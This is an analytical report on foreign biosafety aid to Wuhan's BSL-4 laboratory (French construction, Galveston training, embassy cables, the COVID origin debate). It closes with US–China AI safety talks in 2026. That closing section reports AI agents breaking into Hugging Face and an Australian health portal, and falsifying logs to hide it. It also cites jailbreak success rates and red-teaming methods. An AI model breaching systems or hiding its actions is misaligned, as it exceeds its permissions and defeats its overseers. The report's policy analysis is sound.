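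The army's role at Wuhan itself is less clear. The French journalist Antoine Izambard wrote in a 2019 book that a company owned by the Chinese army built the laboratory. Outlook India's *How Coronavirus Could Be Part Of China's Biological Attack Programme*, an extract from a different and much more polemical book, repeats his claim. Laske and Massey name the main contractor as IPPR Engineering International and do not mention military ownership. There is better evidence that the army could enter when it needed to. Le Monde reported that a major general from the army's biological defence unit moved into the laboratory at the end of January 2020, officially to develop a vaccine. This is normal for an army in an epidemic, but it also shows that the laboratory's civilian status depended on a decision by the Chinese government.

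### The guarantees

French officials had begun asking for guarantees before 2002, while a socialist government shared power with Chirac. A senior security official told Laske and Massey that they meant to stop the project by adding conditions to each draft. Several of these conditions reached the final text, though many did not.

China promised in 2004 to strengthen its laws on possessing, transporting, importing and exporting dangerous pathogens, drawing on French rules. The laws were to cover an inventory of strains and its inspection. An addendum in 2006 committed China to bring its technical standards for the laboratory into line with international ones, with help from the French standards body AFNOR and the health products regulator. The agreement also gave the joint steering committee a part in choosing the laboratory's research, evaluating it every year and ensuring that the results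 were published.

France would advise on managing risk and quality. Joint research was supposed to start only after this, according to a government reply to a member of parliament, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*.

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train Chinese researchers in Lyon | Inserm trained six in 2009 and three more in 2015 and 2016 |
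| Align Chinese rules and standards with French or international ones | French agencies advised; their officials doubted that the new rules would be enforced |
| Oversee research through the joint committee | The committee last met in June 2016, before the laboratory opened |
| Bring about 50 French scientists into joint work (announced in 2017) | No French researcher was working in the laboratory by 2020 |
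| Provide French help with risk and quality | A French expert was posted to the institute from 2017 |

The agreement's main weakness was that France had no planned response to a breach. One civil servant said that when he and his colleagues asked what to do if China did not comply, their managers admitted that they "had nothing to put on the table". The French also found it hard to judge China's written rules from Paris. Another official pointed out that most of the Chinese technical standards were described as compulsory, but that the French could learn little from this about who applied them or what happened to anyone who broke them.

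### The quarrel of 2010

China had hoped to lay the first stone in 2009. When that date passed, Mérieux wrote to the French government, complained of incompetent officials and threatened to resign. According to the foreign ministry note, he called AFNOR's proposal incomplete and unsuitable, said the training for Chinese staff had the wrong priorities, and objected that the French side had still not finished analysing the Chinese safety documents. He warned that the laboratory might not be certified or, worse, might open and have a "serious biological accident" for which people would hold France partly responsible.

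The civil servants Mérieux attacked were offended, since they had been the ones warning about safety. Both sides used the risk of an accident to support what they already wanted. Mérieux wanted to send better help faster, and the officials wanted to wait until China had adequate rules.

Mérieux won the dispute. Hélène Duchêne, the senior diplomat who drafted the reply, wrote that his criticism largely reflected reality and that some French participants were slowing the project down. Kouchner says Sarkozy then decided to go ahead. Jean-Michel Hubert, a senior civil servant who had once worked for Chirac, replaced the scientist who coordinated the committee, and several officials left. Roselyne Bachelot, then health minister, explains Hubert's appointment more kindly, saying he was there to keep a close watch on both the French and the Chinese.

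The delay had other causes besides French objections. Raoul blamed complex specifications, different building practices and the language barrier. The 2017 news report adds China's inexperience, its slow approval procedures and trouble keeping the project funded.

### What France handed over and what it refused

Tourret Jonery, the Lyon architects who had designed that city's laboratory, also designed the Wuhan building, which is nearly a replica. Another French firm, Clima Plus, was responsible for containment. Other small, specialised French companies took part, but Le Monde reports that at the last moment China insisted on its own project manager. The building has four floors, with waste treatment on the bottom floor and laboratories and animal rooms on the main floor, as well as air-handling equipment. Construction lasted from the summer of 2011 to around the end of 2014 and cost 300 million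 yuan, or about $44 million.

Under the same agreement, France delivered four mobile BSL-3 laboratories and helped set up an Institut Pasteur in Shanghai.

Researchers spent three weeks in Lyon practising in pressurised suits until they could do every step by habit, including unplugging and reconnecting their air supply as they moved between rooms. They then had several more weeks of tests and supervision before they could open the freezer where the viruses were kept. A French expert also gave safety training in 2010, and other staff trained in the United States. But Inserm trained nine people, a small group for a laboratory of this size, and they would have to pass on what they had learned to everyone else.

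After construction ended, China repeatedly asked France for virus strains from the Lyon laboratory. Inserm, the health authorities and the office that coordinates national defence and security all refused, because they thought France had lost control of what happened in Wuhan. Yves Lévy, the head of Inserm, who had succeeded Mérieux as co-president, also refused further technical support because France could not monitor the Wuhan laboratory.

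Laske and Massey write that Lévy had never been in favour of the project. Cazeneuve, however, told Le Monde that Lévy had strongly urged him to come to the opening. Both accounts can be true if Lévy wanted to publicly maintain the relationship while limiting what France gave away.

### After the opening

China's national accreditation service approved the laboratory on 13 January 2017, and Cazeneuve attended the ceremony on 23 February. He promised €1 million a year for five years, joint programmes with Lyon and continued French advice on quality and safety. He said the steering committee could discuss the details at its next meeting that spring, but three years later that meeting had not taken place.

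In January 2018 the institute announced that the laboratory was starting work and that Chinese scientists could now study the most dangerous organisms "in their own lab", as quoted in China Daily's *Top-level biosafety lab begins work*. The National Health Commission published the same announcement under the same title (2018). It credits the French cooperation and says that the laboratory would serve as a national research centre, a collection of pathogens and an international reference laboratory, and that China was ready to welcome foreign scientists. Yuan had said in 2017 that "transparency is the basis of the lab" and that international projects would make it more open.

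His institute was not very open in practice. According to ThePrint's summary, managers had for years reminded staff of the rules on state secrets and told them to beware of foreign spies, and the institute never disclosed which viruses it kept in the laboratory. Raoul was deputy director of a scientific council at the institute but heard nothing from it and believes it never met. He had visited the building several times and thought it was well designed, but had never seen it in operation.

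France kept some involvement in the laboratory. The foreign ministry sent René Courcol, a specialist in infectious diseases, to check procedures during an 18-month trial period without viruses. In January 2021 the government still said that a French expert at the institute was helping the laboratory meet two international standards, one for quality management and one for testing laboratories. The member of parliament who had asked about the agreement also asked whether the laboratory already met these standards, and claimed that regular audits were compulsory, but the government did not respond to either point. Courcol declined to tell Le Monde which rooms he had been able to enter.

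Some research cooperation also continued outside Wuhan. In November 2017 the Institut Pasteur, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Mérieux foundation agreed to fund a group in Shanghai that would work in connection with the BSL-4 laboratory. Institut Pasteur's *Four-year research group to be set up in China* (2017) gives the group's budget as €150,000 a year. This was much less than Cazeneuve had promised. A senior figure at Pasteur later said the institute never knew what went on in the Wuhan laboratory after it was delivered.

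Around the same time, the new foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked the embassy in Beijing to find out how much cooperation was taking place. There seemed to be almost none. A participant remembers that stormy meetings in Paris with Inserm and the research ministry led to no progress.

Who was to blame is still unsettled. Bachelot said in 2020 that China might have shut the French out, but that France might also have handled the matter badly or lost interest in this kind of cooperation. A former adviser to François Hollande, president from 2012 to 2017, said that real China specialists had always known that China would not let the French into its research teams.

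### Influence before and after delivery

France had the most leverage before construction began in 2011. It could have refused to release the designs, or withheld the containment equipment until China's rules on strains were in force. By 2015 the building was finished and the first researchers had been trained. A Chinese agency was responsible for certifying the laboratory, and a civil servant dated France's complete loss of control to that step.

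But the quarrel of 2010 shows that France's earlier influence was partly theoretical. A threat to withhold the laboratory would have worked only if the French government had been willing to carry it out. Chirac and Sarkozy both wanted the project to succeed, and China could see that the sceptical officials in Paris were losing the argument. Those officials could delay the work but could not get their own leaders to insist on conditions.

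China's repeated requests for virus strains show that France still had something China wanted after delivering the laboratory. In principle, France could have traded strains for regular access to the laboratory. But if the fear of weapons work was justified, this would have been a bad trade, because France would have been supplying dangerous viruses to the country it suspected.

Lévy's refusal of technical support is harder to defend on the shared-harm argument. If an accident in Wuhan could harm France, so could leaving the laboratory with less expert help. By this stage, much of what a donor can still withdraw is help with safety, and withdrawing it increases the danger the donor wanted to reduce. The foreign ministry's decision to send Courcol makes more sense on this view, even if he saw only part of the building.

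The United States could always stop the next payment of its grants in Russia, but France had no further payment to withhold once it had delivered the laboratory in Wuhan. Regular payments would have given France a reason to be there in the years after 2017, when it most wanted to know what was going on, though they would have secured access only while they lasted.

France did not get much early warning either, although disease control had been the main reason for the project. Bili was in Wuhan on 19 December 2019 and met people from its universities, hospitals and government, but nobody mentioned a new disease. The French consul general in the city, who had many contacts among hospital doctors, learned of it from the official announcement on 31 December.

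## American training, warnings and funding in Wuhan

While French firms were finishing the Wuhan building, the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas began training some of the people who would work in it. Galveston is part of the University of Texas Medical Branch and runs an established BSL-4 laboratory. During this period, American agencies also funded research on bat viruses at the Wuhan institute through separate grants. After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, politicians and journalists often discussed the training and the grants as one thing.

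### An American official's tour

Ping Chen ran the Beijing office of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the branch of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds research on infections. Around October 2017, shortly before the laboratory started work, Chen toured it and wrote *Summary on China’s Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*. Senate staff later transcribed the report, with some lines still blacked out.

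Chen's guide was a technician who had trained to work in the laboratory. He said that because it was the first of its kind in China, the staff had to learn "everything from zero". They relied on colleagues who had worked in BSL-4 laboratories abroad to teach them. Chen concluded that the laboratory needed support with training. Chen wrote that the Lyon laboratory had helped build the Wuhan laboratory but had not taught its staff how to operate it, while Galveston had given some training. Chen thought the institute would welcome technical help from NIAID too.

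The remark about Lyon is too sweeping. Inserm had trained nine Chinese researchers there. According to CNN (2020), a French official told American diplomats in April 2018 that French experts had provided "guidance and biosafety training" and would continue to. The technician may have meant that nobody from Lyon was teaching staff in the Wuhan building itself, and Chen seems to have relied on his word. But even on the French account, very few people in Wuhan had worked in a BSL-4 laboratory.

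### What Galveston taught

Galveston's director, James Le Duc, hoped to build a lasting partnership through training and joint studies, according to his emails with Chen from August 2014, which the activist group Judicial Watch obtained (Chen and LeDuc, 2021). A Chinese postdoctoral researcher, Han Xia, was learning to do research in Galveston's BSL-4 laboratory and to maintain and operate such a building. Le Duc expected her to help oversee the Wuhan laboratory after she returned. He also asked Chen to consider American support for the joint studies.

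In 2020 the US Education Department investigated the university's foreign ties, and a lawyer for the university listed its contacts with the Wuhan institute in a letter, Wernick (2020), *UT System Supplemental Response to Department of Education April 24, 2020 Notice*. The table gives the main training and visits from the letter.

| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Yuan Zhiming, the laboratory's director, and Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's bat coronavirus research | One day of an online course on reliable data from animal studies in BSL-4 laboratories |
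| 2013 to 2016 | Han Xia | Research on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and other tick-borne viruses |
| April 2015 | Yuan | A tour, and talks about BSL-4 training and joint research |
| April and May 2016 | Dasheng Zheng | Building management, basic laboratory operations and general containment practice |
| April 2018 | Han Xia and Yi Huang | Two and a half days on good practice in BSL-3 laboratories |
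| August 2018 | Yuan | A tour, and a seminar he gave on the Wuhan laboratory |

Han Xia's three years in Texas were worth far more than the short courses, because she could practise under supervision until the routines became habits. Wernick names five other postdoctoral fellows and two visiting scientists. Most of them studied Zika, West Nile and related viruses, and none is listed as studying coronaviruses. The American and Chinese academies of sciences also held four joint workshops between 2015 and 2019. The one in Galveston in January 2018 covered new diseases, biosafety, biosecurity and the engineering of containment buildings.

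Back in Wuhan, Han Xia and her colleagues used what they had learned abroad to train others. In 2017 they set up the country's first course for BSL-4 staff, which Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*:

1. Applicants must already be skilled at lower containment levels, particularly BSL-3, and must pass medical and security checks. A preliminary test shows what each of them needs to learn.
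2. They attend lectures of about 45 minutes each, chosen from 14 topics according to their job, and must score more than 90 percent in an examination.
3. They practise in a mock laboratory, which has airtight doors, air hoses and a chemical shower but no microbes. They learn to inspect and wear the suits, clean up spills, dispose of waste and respond to alarms. Those who will handle animals take an extra module on bites and sharp instruments.
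4. They work in the real laboratory under a mentor for a set number of hours and visits.
5. The director reviews their records and certifies them at one of three grades. Green staff may enter only under the guidance of an expert or mentor, orange staff may enter independently, and red staff may also teach.

The course combined theory, practical exercises and mentored work. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (2008), American advice by Le Duc and other specialists, had recommended the same combination. The course's seven main instructors were members of staff. Four had trained in Lyon, two in Galveston and one in Geelong, Australia.

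Training foreign instructors is an efficient way to help, since seven people can teach a whole laboratory. Xia and colleagues describe how their course works but offer no evidence that it reduced mistakes. They hoped it would become the basis for national standards as China built more high-containment laboratories. The people who trained the instructors might therefore make those laboratories safer too, or make it easier to staff ones they would never have agreed to help.

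### The clause on secret files

On 20 October 2017, around the time of Chen's tour, Galveston and the Wuhan institute signed a five-year agreement to cooperate on training and research. It limited exchanges of viruses to scientific purposes and classed everything the two sides exchanged as confidential. Even after the agreement ended, either side could ask the other to return or destroy these "secret files", along with any materials and equipment, and to keep no copies. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the agreement and published it in *Wuhan lab can delete data in ‘explosive’ legal agreement with U.S. lab*.

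The clause was a serious mistake for a public university, which has to keep records under Texas and federal rules. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "memory hole" and asked Le Duc whether anyone had ever used it (Roy, 2022). The university told U.S. Right to Know that its Chinese partners had never asked it to destroy records and that it had destroyed none. It added that the partnership had involved no grants or joint patents, and that the laboratories had never researched coronaviruses together. It admitted that the clause was badly drafted and might conflict with state law. The university had signed the same terms with the Harbin laboratory and drafted them for the one in Kunming. It then terminated all the agreements.

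Even if nobody used the clause, it put the records of joint work at risk, and a donor may need those records years later if something goes wrong. An agreement should protect them, with exceptions for patents or personal data if necessary.

The partnership did little for Galveston when the pandemic began. In 2019 Galveston's staff were still planning to strengthen ties with Wuhan, according to emails in U.S. Right to Know (2022). But Galveston faced delays in getting a sample of the COVID-19 virus from its partner, and its first sample came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

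The State Department claimed in 2021 that the institute had also done classified research for the Chinese military, including animal experiments, since at least 2017. Shi had said that there was none at her laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *State Department cables* reports that a heading in one released cable mentions "robust cooperation" between the institute and what is probably the army's medical academy, but the text under the heading is blacked out. If the State Department is right, Galveston was training staff at an institute that also served the military, though the trainees may not have taken part in the military work and that work may not have concerned weapons.

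### The embassy cables of 2018

On 19 January 2018 the American embassy sent Washington a cable on the new laboratory, headed *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory*. Several passages closely follow Chen's report, so the two are not independent evidence. The embassy relayed a remark, apparently from someone at the institute, that the laboratory had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators needed to safely operate" it. The embassy wrote that Galveston's help might reduce the shortage over time, and that the institute would welcome more help from American and international organisations as it worked out its procedures.

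The diplomats were also disappointed that the laboratory was doing so little. China's health authorities had approved work on only three viruses (Ebola, Nipah and a strain of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever), and the government would not let the institute import Ebola. In their cable, the diplomats cited these limits as a reason to doubt Beijing's commitment to disease control. But as long as the laboratory lacked trained staff, keeping Ebola out was a simple and effective safety measure. More training would have made each experiment safer but also allowed more experiments, another example of the activity effect.

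The consulate in Wuhan sent a second cable in April, after another visit. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* quotes the consulate as saying that the laboratory offered opportunities for exchanges of experts, "especially in light of the lab’s shortage of trained staff".

The cables became famous two years later, in April 2020, when the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin quoted the January cable in *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab*. He wrote that the cables had argued for more American support because the institute's research on bat coronaviruses was important but dangerous. One official told him the cable was a "warning shot", but the American government sent no extra help in response.

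Feith, a former State Department official, told Congress that a colleague alerted him to the cables in February 2020 (Feith 2023). The cables circulated in the administration as officials debated whether the virus had come from a laboratory, and one official told Rogin that the cables supported the accident theory. On 24 April, ten days after Rogin's column appeared, NIH cancelled a grant that had supported bat coronavirus research in Wuhan.

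A shortage of trained staff can be a reason to help or to withdraw. Training is the obvious remedy if the institute will use it well and the work will go ahead anyway. If the managers are likely to take risks regardless, or if foreign support is what makes the dangerous work possible, the donor should stop. The cable shows a shortage, but gives little evidence of how the managers would have responded to training or to a loss of support.

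Critics of the column doubt that the cable was a safety warning. Pekingnology's *Josh Rogin's WashPo column & book misrepresents a U.S. diplomatic cable* argues that the diplomats were worried about productivity. Its author works for Xinhua, China's state news agency, though he writes the newsletter in a personal capacity. The released text gives him considerable support. Its summary says the shortage of trained people limits the laboratory's "current productivity", and the cable discusses the shortage under a heading on obstacles to research. South China Morning Post also found no safety concern about the coronavirus research in the released cables. But the diplomats did write that the laboratory needed trained people to operate safely, and the State Department blacked out several passages. Rogin later claimed that the blacked-out passages warned of an outbreak starting at the laboratory.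 The department has not confirmed his claim.

When the cable came out in July 2020, a news report carried by NDTV sensibly concluded that the cable neither strengthened nor ruled out the theory of a laboratory accident.

### Training, grants and containment levels

The Galveston training was meant to help people work safely, mostly in the BSL-4 laboratory. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIAID grant for a different purpose, to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats with the Wuhan institute, according to another released email (Chen, 2021). Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, told Congress in 2021 that about $600,000 had gone to the institute over five years.

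The January cable describes the results of a five-year survey funded by NIAID, the American aid agency USAID and several Chinese agencies. Shi's team found viruses in a single cave in Yunnan that together contained all the genetic building blocks of the 2003 SARS virus. Some could attach to the receptor on human cells that the SARS virus uses, so they might be able to infect people directly. These findings could help health officials prepare for another outbreak, but collecting and testing such viruses also creates new opportunities for infection. People still dispute whether any of the American-funded experiments were gain-of-function research, partly because they define the term differently.

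The coronavirus work also took place at lower levels of containment than BSL-4. None of the three viruses approved for the BSL-4 laboratory was a coronavirus, and the cable notes that the institute still lacked permission to study the SARS virus there. Shi told the journal *Science* in 2020 that her group did its coronavirus research in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. Much of the public argument left this out. Even the otherwise careful South China Morning Post report placed the coronavirus research in the BSL-4 laboratory.

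A shortage of BSL-4 technicians is therefore weak evidence of how safely Shi's group worked. For the same reason, the French building and most of Galveston's training would have done little to prevent an accident with a bat coronavirus. The most relevant course was the one on BSL-3 practice in April 2018, which lasted two and a half days and had two participants from Wuhan.

Chinese laboratories generally needed that kind of help. According to *Wuhan expert’s concerns over lab safety* (Birrell, 2020), Yuan himself wrote in 2019 that most of them lacked specialised biosafety managers and engineers and relied on part-time researchers instead. The SARS infections in Beijing in 2004 had already pointed to the same weakness. A donor who feared an escape could probably have achieved more by paying for biosafety managers in ordinary laboratories than by concentrating on one prestigious building.

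### The disputed origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 virus first infected people. Someone may have caught it from an infected animal, perhaps at a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, or through research, either in a laboratory or while collecting samples. American agencies disagree about which is more likely, and most have little confidence in their answers. The table gives the positions each body had made public by the date shown.

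| Body | Position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four intelligence agencies (2023) | Natural infection from an animal | Low |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| Energy Department (2023) | Laboratory-associated incident | Low |
| CIA (January 2025) | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
| World Health Organization's expert group (June 2025) | Evidence favours an animal origin; a laboratory accident remains possible | No formal level |

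In American intelligence reports, low confidence means that the information is scant, questionable or hard to piece together. An agency that leans towards a laboratory accident with low confidence may be quite close in its view to one that leans the other way. Counting the agencies as separate votes would also be a mistake, because they share much of the same evidence.

Politicians have often been more certain. Texas A&M Bush School's *Muddy Waters* (2024) lists four Republican-led congressional reports that concluded the virus had probably escaped by accident from the Wuhan institute. *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, published in June 2026 by Tulsi Gabbard's office, ODNI, goes further. It treats a laboratory origin as established and accuses Fauci of working with intelligence officials to suppress it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that ODNI's documents include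 a whistleblower's complaints and a 2018 State Department cable.

If the accusations are true, officials handled the question dishonestly, but that would not show where the virus came from. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that defence analysts were considering the laboratory theory by March 2020, and that some of them later judged an engineered virus plausible. Most of the intelligence agencies have nevertheless concluded that nobody engineered the virus.

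The institute denies any connection with the outbreak. The World Health Organization's group asked China for genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in the markets, and information on research and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories, but China did not provide this material. Neither France nor Galveston had the access needed to obtain it.

The origin of the virus matters to the shared-harm argument. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, an accident in a rival state killed millions around the world, and even expensive prevention would have been worth the cost. If collecting and testing bat viruses led to that accident, this would also count against American grants for such work. If the virus came directly from wildlife, the pandemic is a better argument for monitoring animals and markets than for improving laboratories.

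### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It requires federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign institutions in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries whose oversight does not meet American standards. The order defines this research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. Within the United States, it suspends federal funding for such work until a new policy is in place.

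Another, broader clause ends funding for other life-science research in the same countries if an agency head decides that the work could reasonably threaten public health, public safety, or economic or national security. A survey of bat viruses in Yunnan could fall under this clause even if nobody altered a virus. Institutions that receive federal grants must certify that they do not take part in or fund dangerous research of this kind abroad, and those that violate this rule can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

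The order restricts research and does not mention a ban on safety training. Teaching a technician to check a suit for leaks or clean up a spill is not research on a pathogen. The State Department's call for proposals that month, which cited the order, allowed for biosafety courses in partner countries. In practice, however, training and research are hard to separate. Han Xia learned containment practice at Galveston while studying a dangerous virus, and joint research of that kind would be much harder to fund in China now. A university that depends on federal grants may also decide that even a harmless course in Wuhan isn't worth the risk of losing them.

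The order changed little for the Wuhan institute itself. In 2023, the US health department had already barred it from federal funding for ten years, after it failed to hand over records about its research and safety.

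## Contacts between the United States and China on AI safety

In May 2026, a year after President Trump restricted American funding for pathogen research in China, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to begin official talks on AI. In September their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They have published little about how the talks or the channel would work.

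### Accidents that reached outside systems

Two incidents in 2026 give some support to the shared-harm argument for AI. Both involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and can often use the internet. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, describes both in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

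These cases are good evidence that accidents happen even during safety testing. The Australian case also shows that an American company's agent can get into a foreign government's computers. Unlike a laboratory infection, which needs a traveller to carry it abroad, an agent with internet access can reach other countries directly.

However, both incidents were security breaches, and their losses were far smaller than a pandemic's. They also began with an American company's systems, so the country with a reason to pay for prevention was Australia, an ally. China could make the same argument about American laboratories. If the United States is to help make Chinese AI safer, the reason has to be the harm that Chinese systems might do.

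The United States has a reason to want better safeguards on Chinese AI, but the evidence for this concerns misuse more than accidents. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), an essay by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer for Foreign Affairs, cites American government tests of a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. When testers used standard tricks to get round its safeguards, it gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. It is also open source, so people anywhere can download and misuse it. The danger is that someone will cause harm on purpose, which in a laboratory would be a problem of biosecurity rather than biosafety.

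### Official contacts since 2024

The table lists the main official contacts.

| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | None of substance; the talks drifted into politics and trade |
| November 2024 | President Biden and Xi met | Both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump visited Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue on AI between the governments |
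| 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York | American proposal for an alert system |
| 25 September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington ended | Announcement of an incident channel, and of a dialogue to meet by November |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

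The Geneva meeting failed because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The United States sent technical specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent diplomats and political officials, who were more concerned with American controls on the sale of advanced AI chips.

The nuclear statement was easier to agree on because it required neither government to change its policy. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, points out that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, whatever the other did. The promise is therefore more likely to last, but the statement may not have changed anyone's behaviour.

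MacCarthy and Schonander say official interest revived on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company decided not to release the model publicly. After the Beijing summit the next month, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". Both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

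*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left chip controls out of the discussion when he proposed the system in September. The White House named the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*), but its spokesman continued to call the talks an AI dialogue. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

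The White House gave no opening date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would pass on, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to offering the other an AI safety method. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a Polish report, says Trump announced after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms. But by early December there was no public sign that the dialogue had taken place as planned or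 that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether the contacts cover military AI

Military AI came up at the Geneva meeting and again in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his words in full.

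This would go further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because the specific promise comes only from what one American official said on television. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign ministry used similar words and mentioned no limits on military systems.

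The promise is also hard to interpret. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether an officer would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. If advance approval were enough, a commander could give one order and leave every later choice of target to a machine. Even requiring confirmation of every strike might not achieve much, because officers under pressure may come to accept whatever a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, warned VOA that this could happen unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans.

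The two armed forces hold their own talks, which would be a natural place to settle such definitions. In November they met in Washington to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreements among American officials slowed progress.

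### What an incident channel could do

Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government warns the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian breach had happened in China, it would probably have led to a warning under Triolo's threshold but might not have under Chan's.

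A low threshold for using the channel would give officials more warnings and more practice, but each side would often have to admit failures to a rival. With a high threshold, they would avoid that embarrassment but might first use the channel in the middle of a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

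A government can only warn another government about incidents it knows of. Triolo said that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Even if companies had to report, they might not know what had happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records an investigator would normally consult.

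A channel could also prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), an essay published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives this as a main reason for talking. If a foreign AI agent breaks into a power company, the victims may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered it to. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating if they believe it. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the government giving the explanation would need to supply technical evidence. That evidence might reveal how its systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

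A channel of this kind mainly helps states respond to accidents. In the inequality used earlier for laboratory aid, it could reduce *L*, the loss from an accident, or *q*, the chance that the damage spreads, but it would do little to make an accident less likely. Limiting the damage can still be very valuable, as it was in the Beijing SARS outbreak. But the channel is closer to the reporting duties in the International Health Regulations than to US assistance to Russian institutes.

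### Proposals for making systems safer

Several writers want the two countries to help each other prevent accidents as well. Knight and Singer propose that they share methods of testing AI but not the results. For example, American and Chinese specialists could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to defeat a model's safety controls. They could compare ways of using other AI models to do part of this work, or of testing agents that write code and browse the internet. They would not reveal the tricks that succeed.

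Knight and Singer divide safeguards in a similar way. They consider it safe to discuss content filters and limits on use, because these work outside the model and can be explained without showing how it was built. They would exclude any safeguard that requires access to a model's inner workings, because discussing it could help a rival build better AI.

Some of the tests they have in mind take place in a biological or chemical laboratory. Researchers with different levels of experience attempt a task with an AI model's help, and evaluators check whether the model makes them faster or more accurate than published literature alone would. Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to run these studies safely, including how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. People trained in laboratory biosafety already know a good deal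 about both.

Knight and Singer cite a precedent from the Cold War, when American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They concede that China has less to contribute on AI, because its regulators long concentrated on politically sensitive content. But China's capacity is growing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Knight and Singer would bring in experts from this laboratory and from Tsinghua, who are close to the Chinese government but outside it, to avoid another failure like Geneva. They also think Britain's AI Security Institute could keep discussions going when relations between the United States and China are bad.

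In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions for its own sake, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. Sheehan expects the United States to learn from China too, which has made developers register and test their models for years without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks Americans could study how that system works without adopting its censorship.

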